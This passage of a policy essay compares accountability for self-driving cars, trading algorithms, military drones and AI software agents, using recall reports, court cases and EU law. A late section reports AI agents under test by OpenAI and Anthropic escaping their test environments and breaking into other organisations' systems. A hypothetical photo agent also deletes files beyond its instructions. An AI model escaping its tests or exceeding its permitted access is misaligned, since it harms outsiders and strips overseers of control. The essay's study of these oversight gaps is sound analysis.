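But stopping is not always safe, because dozens of cars that stall for the same reason can close part of a city. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

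### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

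Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before the car reacted to an emergency, because false alarms made it brake too often. The company had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test software was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies, but Vasquez was looking at a phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip.

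The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing causes at Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against the complacency that builds up when automation usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

An Arizona prosecutor found in 2019 no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

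Vasquez's case is only a partial example of the moral crumple zone, because an attentive driver could have braked. But Vasquez did not choose the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's automatic braking or remove the second crew member. The people who made those decisions, which affected every car in the test fleet, faced no charges.

### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was penalised after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, mostly for what it told officials. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible default because it clears the road, but here it added to her injuries.

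The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023), the department cited the cars' safety and misrepresentation by the company. It said Cruise had at first shown investigators only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise denied withholding any of the video.

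In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, for incomplete crash reports. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In a deal with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. These payments, about $2.1 million in total, were for poor disclosure, not for the pedestrian's injuries. Press reports put the company's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

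Concealment is easier to prove than negligence. Prosecutors needed only Cruise's report and the video to show that the report was false. Proving that the company's software was negligently designed would have required experts and a standard of care for a very unusual crash.

### One fault in 3,067 cars

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, describes a common kind of fault, in which a change to one part of the software makes another part misbehave. Waymo's software had a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

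The older feature had caused no such trouble until the prediction method changed. Perrow thought designers could not fully foresee this kind of interaction. All 3,067 cars had the fault.

Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, a safety committee ordered an early fix on 30 October, and the last car received the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*, so it covered up to 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour, and no car hit anyone because of it.

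The update reached every car in 12 days, but it may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

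The school bus recall was the first of five in 12 months.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into standing water | Tighter limits on where cars may drive, while engineers worked on a fix |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | A pause in freeway driving, then an update |
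| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with the update unfinished |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, complete before the filing |

The July filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 entries into construction zones. Twelve of them happened on two days, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco area on 18 May. An average rate per mile would hide this clustering, which is typical of a fault shared across vehicles.

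Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all the affected cars by 29 June. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers. Nobody was hurt. California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures after the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in other states. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

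An operator can fix a whole fleet quickly only if its engineers understand the fault. Until they do, narrowing the operational design domain is more dependable than attempting a fix. For example, cars kept off freeways cannot drive into freeway construction zones.

### How safe the cars are

Despite these faults, Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. Waymo says they had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

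| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies a fall from about 58 to three. A count this small could differ substantially from the long-run average by chance. If crashes are independent, three is consistent with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

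Waymo produces this analysis itself, so it calls for some caution. But its crash reports go to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the number of crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The estimate for human drivers is harder to check because many people never report minor crashes. Serious crashes usually leave police and hospital records, so the 95% figure depends less on estimates of unreported crashes.

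The figures also apply only to certain roads. Quartz notes that the cars drive on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says it uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison is a poor guide to freeways, where the cars had some of their worst recent trouble. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. At the national rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths.

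As with weapons, the total can rise even as the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles was falling.

As with drones, a good safety record is weak evidence that a fleet has no shared fault. The school bus fault was present in every car for weeks and caused no recorded injuries, although a child stepping out at the wrong moment could have been hurt.

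### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's remote workers help its cars with situations that the software cannot resolve. About 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, several times the eight to 12 robots that one operator could command in earlier studies.

Seventy workers can support 3,000 cars because they answer requests from the cars' software instead of watching the cars. The software can reject their advice. If all 3,000 cars were driving, the workers could give each one at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, which is enough if cars need help rarely and at different times. In the San Francisco blackout, many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at once, and Waymo later said the backlog had delayed some answers.

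Companies give their remote workers different powers:

- At Waymo, only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About half the remote workers are in the Philippines.
- Tesla's workers can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.
- May Mobility's workers cannot drive. They suggest or approve a route, and the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it records every suggestion in the vehicle's log.
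- Motional's cars make their way to a safe stop if the connection fails while a worker is helping.

These details come mostly from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a Senate inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the workers are or how a growing fleet affects them. Motional did reveal that the kind of help has changed, with unusual stationary obstacles falling from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026.

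Remote workers can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

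The senator's report cites the case as a reason to ask whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, because the worker was in Michigan, where the typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. As happened aboard USS Vincennes, a person overruled a machine whose initial response was right. This case came after the November update, so the later school bus incidents may have several causes, and another software fix might not address all of them.

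### Who answers for the driving

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces that assumption for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for dangerous or careless driving that occurs while the car is driving itself.

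Despite this immunity, the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives adequate warning that it needs a driver. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car. The Act requires authorised cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. These companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and senior managers can be guilty too. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

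An earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation separately. It requires the car's insurer to pay the victim when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find the fault in the software, which was the hardest step for the relatives in the tractor case.

American law is less uniform because states regulate driving and issue permits, while the federal government regulates vehicle safety. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send a "notice of noncompliance" to a company whose driverless car breaks a traffic law. A company can lose its permit for repeated or serious violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those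 officials can order cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Permits let the state restrict self-driving cars quickly, while victims who sue may wait years for a court to award damages. The DMV stopped Waymo's freeway driving two days after the last three incidents. The DMV has rarely used such powers. An analysis for the California Assembly Transportation Committee found that, up to that point, it had acted against manufacturers only twice since it began authorising the cars.

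An NHTSA order from 2021 governs federal crash reporting. A third amendment took effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Companies now generally have five days to report a serious crash, up from one under the previous version. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*. The child had minor injuries.

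The order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus or enters a construction zone without hitting anything does not trigger a report. People outside Waymo noticed many of these incidents. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and many school buses have cameras that film passing cars. Waymo also found cases through its own monitoring, but the district's records meant the regulator did not have to rely on the company.

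Driver-assistance systems raise a different legal problem because the person at the wheel still has to supervise. In 2023, California juries found in Tesla's favour in two cases about its Autopilot system, one of which involved a death. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver, who was using Autopilot, was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

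The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. Dividing responsibility is the verdict's most useful feature for other machines, because it let the jury blame an inattentive supervisor without excusing the company that designed a system for people to supervise. The Arizona prosecutors in the Uber case could not divide a criminal charge this way.

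Evidence mattered a great deal in the Florida case. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The victims had access to the wreck, and a judge could order the company to hand over records.

### What armies could copy

Issuing a recall notice like Waymo's school bus notice would be the easiest of these practices for an army to adopt. The four-page notice identifies the faulty software release, gives the number of affected cars and the date of the first known case, and describes the fix. An army could send a similar notice, classified if necessary, to its inspector general and to every unit that has the same software.

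Armies could also tighten the limits on a weapon's use whenever they find a fault they do not yet understand. If drones mistook covered trailers for tanks, a commander could bar them from searching farm roads until engineers had retrained the software. Such restrictions are more dangerous in war than in California, because soldiers may die if their drones cannot search a road the enemy is using, whereas Waymo's passengers only have a slower journey when its cars stop using freeways.

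California's two-minute rule could be adapted to protect a hospital that opens near the front line. Headquarters would send the hospital's location to all drones in the area, and the drones would treat it as off limits. But this would protect the hospital only from drones that can receive the message.

Better records of what autonomous systems do would be useful even without new technology. Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. An army that logged how long its drones searched, and how many vehicles they examined but did not attack, would have part of the denominator it needs to calculate an error rate. That denominator was missing for the Patriot missile system.

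The British offence of withholding safety information might do more than any of these. A legislature could make it a crime for a contractor or official to hide a known failure from the people who approve a weapon. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to kill civilians, and no foreign victim would have to bring a case. But prosecutors would need access to secret test results and a government willing to let them use those results as evidence.

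Other practices depend on institutions that barely exist in war. Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian was several times its fines, and the Florida victims got the data they needed because they could sue. Relatives of people killed by an American drone face state immunity and the contractor's legal defences, and the wreck may lie behind enemy lines. Insurers reward safe driving because they pay for crashes, but ordinary policies exclude war. The California DMV can ban Waymo from a freeway because it does not depend on Waymo's cars, whereas the Pentagon wants to use the weapons it approves.

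Armies would also have much less time to correct a fault. Waymo took eight weeks to deal with the school bus problem, and its cars kept driving throughout because each error was unlikely to hurt anyone. If 3,067 one-way drones shared a fault that took as long to correct, an army in heavy fighting might use them all before the update was ready.

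## Lessons for automated trading and software agents

A faulty trading program can ruin a firm in less than an hour, so American law requires stockbrokers to put hard limits on their systems before sending any orders to an exchange. Most companies that let AI agents work on their computers face no comparable rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. It lost more than $460 million in one morning after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

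Knight's router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, split each customer order into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician did not copy it to the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

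When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other investors suffered too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

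Knight's system began e-mailing warnings to staff at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. The 97 e-mails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and nothing connected the limit to the router. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic stop at that point would have prevented almost the entire loss.

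Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg as well, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

Installing the code in stages did not protect Knight. The exchange's programme began on 1 August, so every server received its first orders under it that morning.

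Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013). It had lost that much every 70 seconds during the trading failure, so the loss was a far stronger incentive to be careful than the penalty. An army has no equivalent incentive when its drones hit the wrong people, because most of the harm falls on others.

### Limits on every order

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The table compares its main requirements with the limits on the 50 drones sent to destroy armour between the river and the railway.

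| | Broker under the market access rule | The 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Attack only objects that score at least 0.95, inside the search box |
| Limit on the total | Reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold | One engagement per drone, so 50 at most |
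| Who controls the limits | The broker, directly and exclusively | The staff who load the settings |
| Who signs | The chief executive, every year | Senior officials, before formal development and before fielding |
| Who can grant an exemption | The SEC, if it finds this to be in the public interest | The deputy secretary of defense, for the senior review |

A broker can place the check between the trading program and the exchange, where it works even if the program has gone wrong, because it only has to compare numbers. A drone usually applies its limits with its own computer, and its most important limit, the type of target, depends on the recognition software that may be at fault. The time and area limits that the Department of Defense directive requires are closer to the broker's check, because it is much easier to check the time and the drone's position than to check whether an object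 is a tank.

A broker can also apply the limit on the total more easily, because all its orders can pass through one place that adds them up, whereas jammed drones cannot keep a shared count.

Direct control means a broker cannot let customers set their own financial limits. The broker may hand certain other checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it keeps overall responsibility. The rule on limits separates the person who wants to trade from the person who decides how much trading is safe. An army could do the same by requiring a second officer to approve any change to the drones' search box or the number of drones.

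The annual certification is the weakest of these safeguards, judging by Knight. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certification that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed documents with a similar error.

The review behind the wording mattered more than the wording itself. In 2011, Knight's staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to set prices. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders. An official who signs for a fleet of drones could make the same mistake by confirming that the listed safeguards work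 without looking for failures they don't cover.

### Who answers for a software agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps on a computer, such as sending e-mails, placing orders or changing files, without a person approving each one. Suppose a photo-storage company rents an agent from a developer and lets customers give it instructions. After the developer updates it, the agent misunderstands requests to "remove duplicates" and permanently deletes every picture taken on the same day as another. It does this to 100 customers a minute for 50 minutes. Most of the 5,000 customers lose family photographs, and one, a wedding photographer, loses a client's pictures.

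In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The agent's acts bind the principal when the agent has proper authority. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Courts can treat it as a tool of the company that uses it.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this do not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to the storage company.

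A developer can be an agent in the legal sense because it is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's software, which employers used to screen applicants, had discriminated against him. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that he could pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If other courts follow the ruling, the people affected may be able to sue a developer directly when its software does part of its client's job.

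A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, so it would be no defence for the developer to say that nobody could have predicted this particular misunderstanding. They argue that a company deploying an agent should expect such harm, since there are published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. The same reasoning applied to the officials who approved the fleet of 10,000 drones.

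The argument is sound, but the customers would also have to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days. The storage company could easily have done that, so the customers would have an easier case against it than against the developer, whose testing they cannot see.

The customers who typed "remove duplicates" did nothing wrong. But a user who told an agent to delete someone else's files would be responsible, just as a commander is responsible for deliberately sending a drone to kill civilians.

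Blycha and colleagues think existing law leaves a "legal attribution gap" and propose a registry that would tie each agent to a legal person. Decided cases suggest courts can usually find a defendant when one company deploys one agent. The gap is more plausible when several companies' agents act together and nobody has a complete record of which agent did what.

Blycha and colleagues also call it an open question whether a company should be liable for its agents without proof of fault (strict liability). They warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if there were no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They have an interest in this argument, because the registry they promote is meant to provide a way to do that.

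### The European product liability directive

The European Union will soon make companies strictly liable for some of this harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive also covers software that customers use over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

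A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The storage customers would still have to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes each step easier:

- Once customers present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
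- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, customers need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

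The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Such rules would have greatly helped the relatives in the tractor case, who could not get the drone's software or test results.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The photo agent's developer could not escape liability by showing that the original version worked. It might still have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Developers of AI models will probably test the limits of that defence.

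The directive does not cover much of the harm that software agents are likely to do. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Companies cannot claim. The wedding photographer therefore has no claim for the client's pictures. The other customers can claim for their lost photographs, but these may have little market value, and national law decides whether sentimental loss counts. The directive does not cover a wrongly refused discount or a lost job opportunity, so it would not have applied to *Moffatt* or *Mobley*.

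Many customers may also have to wait for the new rules to cover them. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Each member state has to pass its own law to apply the directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally cannot rely on the directive alone to sue a private company.

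Each country's own law still governs claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier for people harmed by AI, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission is consulting on this until 14 January 2027 and expects to report late that year.

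### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to prevent harm as well as pay for it. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act specifically mentions that this person should be aware of automation bias. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to competent people.

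These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

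A system that a company puts on the market before the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, though public authorities' systems have separate rules. A company could therefore sell recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties for years by leaving its design alone. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements.

The photo-storage agent would probably never be high-risk, because deleting pictures is not on the Act's list. The same is true of most agents that shop, book travel or organise files. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to the drones.

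### When agents left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. In both cases the company that developed the agent also ran it, so it was clear which company was accountable. The dispute is about whether the law applies to tests and whether the precautions were adequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. Some lawyers argued that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the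 EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported.

Directive 3000.09 raises a similar question about drones that an army "tests" against a real enemy. In both cases, the effect on outsiders seems a better guide than the developer's label, because outsiders never agreed to take part in the test.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though they could be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

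Fifteen US states were demanding information from OpenAI, according to a Pennsylvania Attorney General press release. California sued the company on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this failure created a public nuisance and broke California's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and address the problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

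California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently. The orders California is seeking on future conduct could matter more than the fines.

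### Rules that an official can switch off

The US government has also set rules in advance for its own use of AI, but the Department of Homeland Security's policy shows that such rules may have little binding force. The policy prohibits staff from relying solely on AI to justify an arrest, a search or a refusal of benefits, and it prohibits improper large-scale surveillance. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, "including prohibited uses of AI", as MeriTalk reported.

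The officer must consult relevant officials and record the reasons for a waiver, and cannot waive the law or government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticizes the waiver in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, saying "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He says the waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and has no expiry date.

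Bowman goes a little too far, since most rules need some exception for emergencies and a written record does constrain a careful official, but is right about the missing safeguards. The Pentagon has to tell Congress when it waives its senior review of an autonomous weapon, and for how long. A broker that wants an exemption from the market access rule has to persuade an outside regulator. It is odd that the Department of Homeland Security can set aside a ban on AI surveillance with fewer checks than the Pentagon faces when it waives that weapons review. Requiring an expiry date and a notice to Congress would fix much of this while still allowing quick exceptions.

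The Pentagon's rules on AI-written code hold developers and their teams responsible instead of prohibiting a use of AI. They "remain fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they generate or modify with AI, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). AI-written code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write.

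This rule works only if the team has time to read the code. Suppose a careful reviewer can check 300 lines an hour and an AI system writes 30,000 lines overnight. Reviewing them would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A commander who wants the update by Friday would leave the team accountable for code nobody had read, which puts the team in the moral crumple zone. Naming a whole team also risks the problem of many hands.

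The instruction, the Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), reduces the work by requiring automated tests with every code change, and it requires automated systems for delivering software. An automated delivery system could have put the same code on all eight of Knight's servers, or raised an alarm when one did not match. It could also deliver a bad update to every drone in minutes, so the army would still need to limit how many drones receive each update at first.

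### What carries over

Limits work best when they are enforced outside the system they restrict. The storage company could give its agent an account that can move files to a bin but cannot empty it. The pictures would survive even if the agent misread every request. Telling the agent to be careful with deletions is a much weaker safeguard, because the agent would have to interpret that instruction with the same model that misread the requests. An army could put a drone's time and area limits on a separate, simple chip that disarms the warhead, so that a fault in the recognition software could not override them. The chip would not stop the drone from mistaking a bus for a tank within those limits.

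Someone also needs clear authority to stop the system. Knight's senior staff watched the position grow while engineers looked for the cause, and the firm had no guidance on when to disconnect. A company should name a person who can shut down its agents without first finding the fault, and should not punish that person for an honest false alarm. An army could do the same for a drone fleet, as long as the drones can receive the order to stop.

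Companies should rehearse the shutdown and time it. If the storage company had stopped its agent after five minutes instead of 50, the agent would have deleted the pictures of 500 customers instead of 5,000. A rehearsal would also show whether the previous version still works. Knight discovered too late that its previous version did not. Software companies could also borrow the time window from drones. If an agent's access expired every hour unless someone renewed it, the agent would eventually stop even if nobody noticed the fault.

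In a staged release, the system has to do real work. The storage company could let 1% of its customers use the updated agent for a week and check what it deleted before offering the update to the rest. The same approach suits the army's interceptors, though a week of good results is weaker evidence when the enemy adapts. Software agents are closer to weapons than to cars in this respect, since criminals also look for ways to trick them.

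The financial limits do not carry over to weapons. A broker can set a dollar limit at which to stop because almost everything it has at stake can be measured in dollars, but a commander judging proportionality has no comparable number to use.

Companies can also sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. The storage company could let its agent rename and move files freely, and require a person to approve only permanent deletions. Deletions might be a small share of the agent's work, so a few reviewers could check each one carefully. An army cannot reduce the number of reviews this way, because every strike on its list is permanent.
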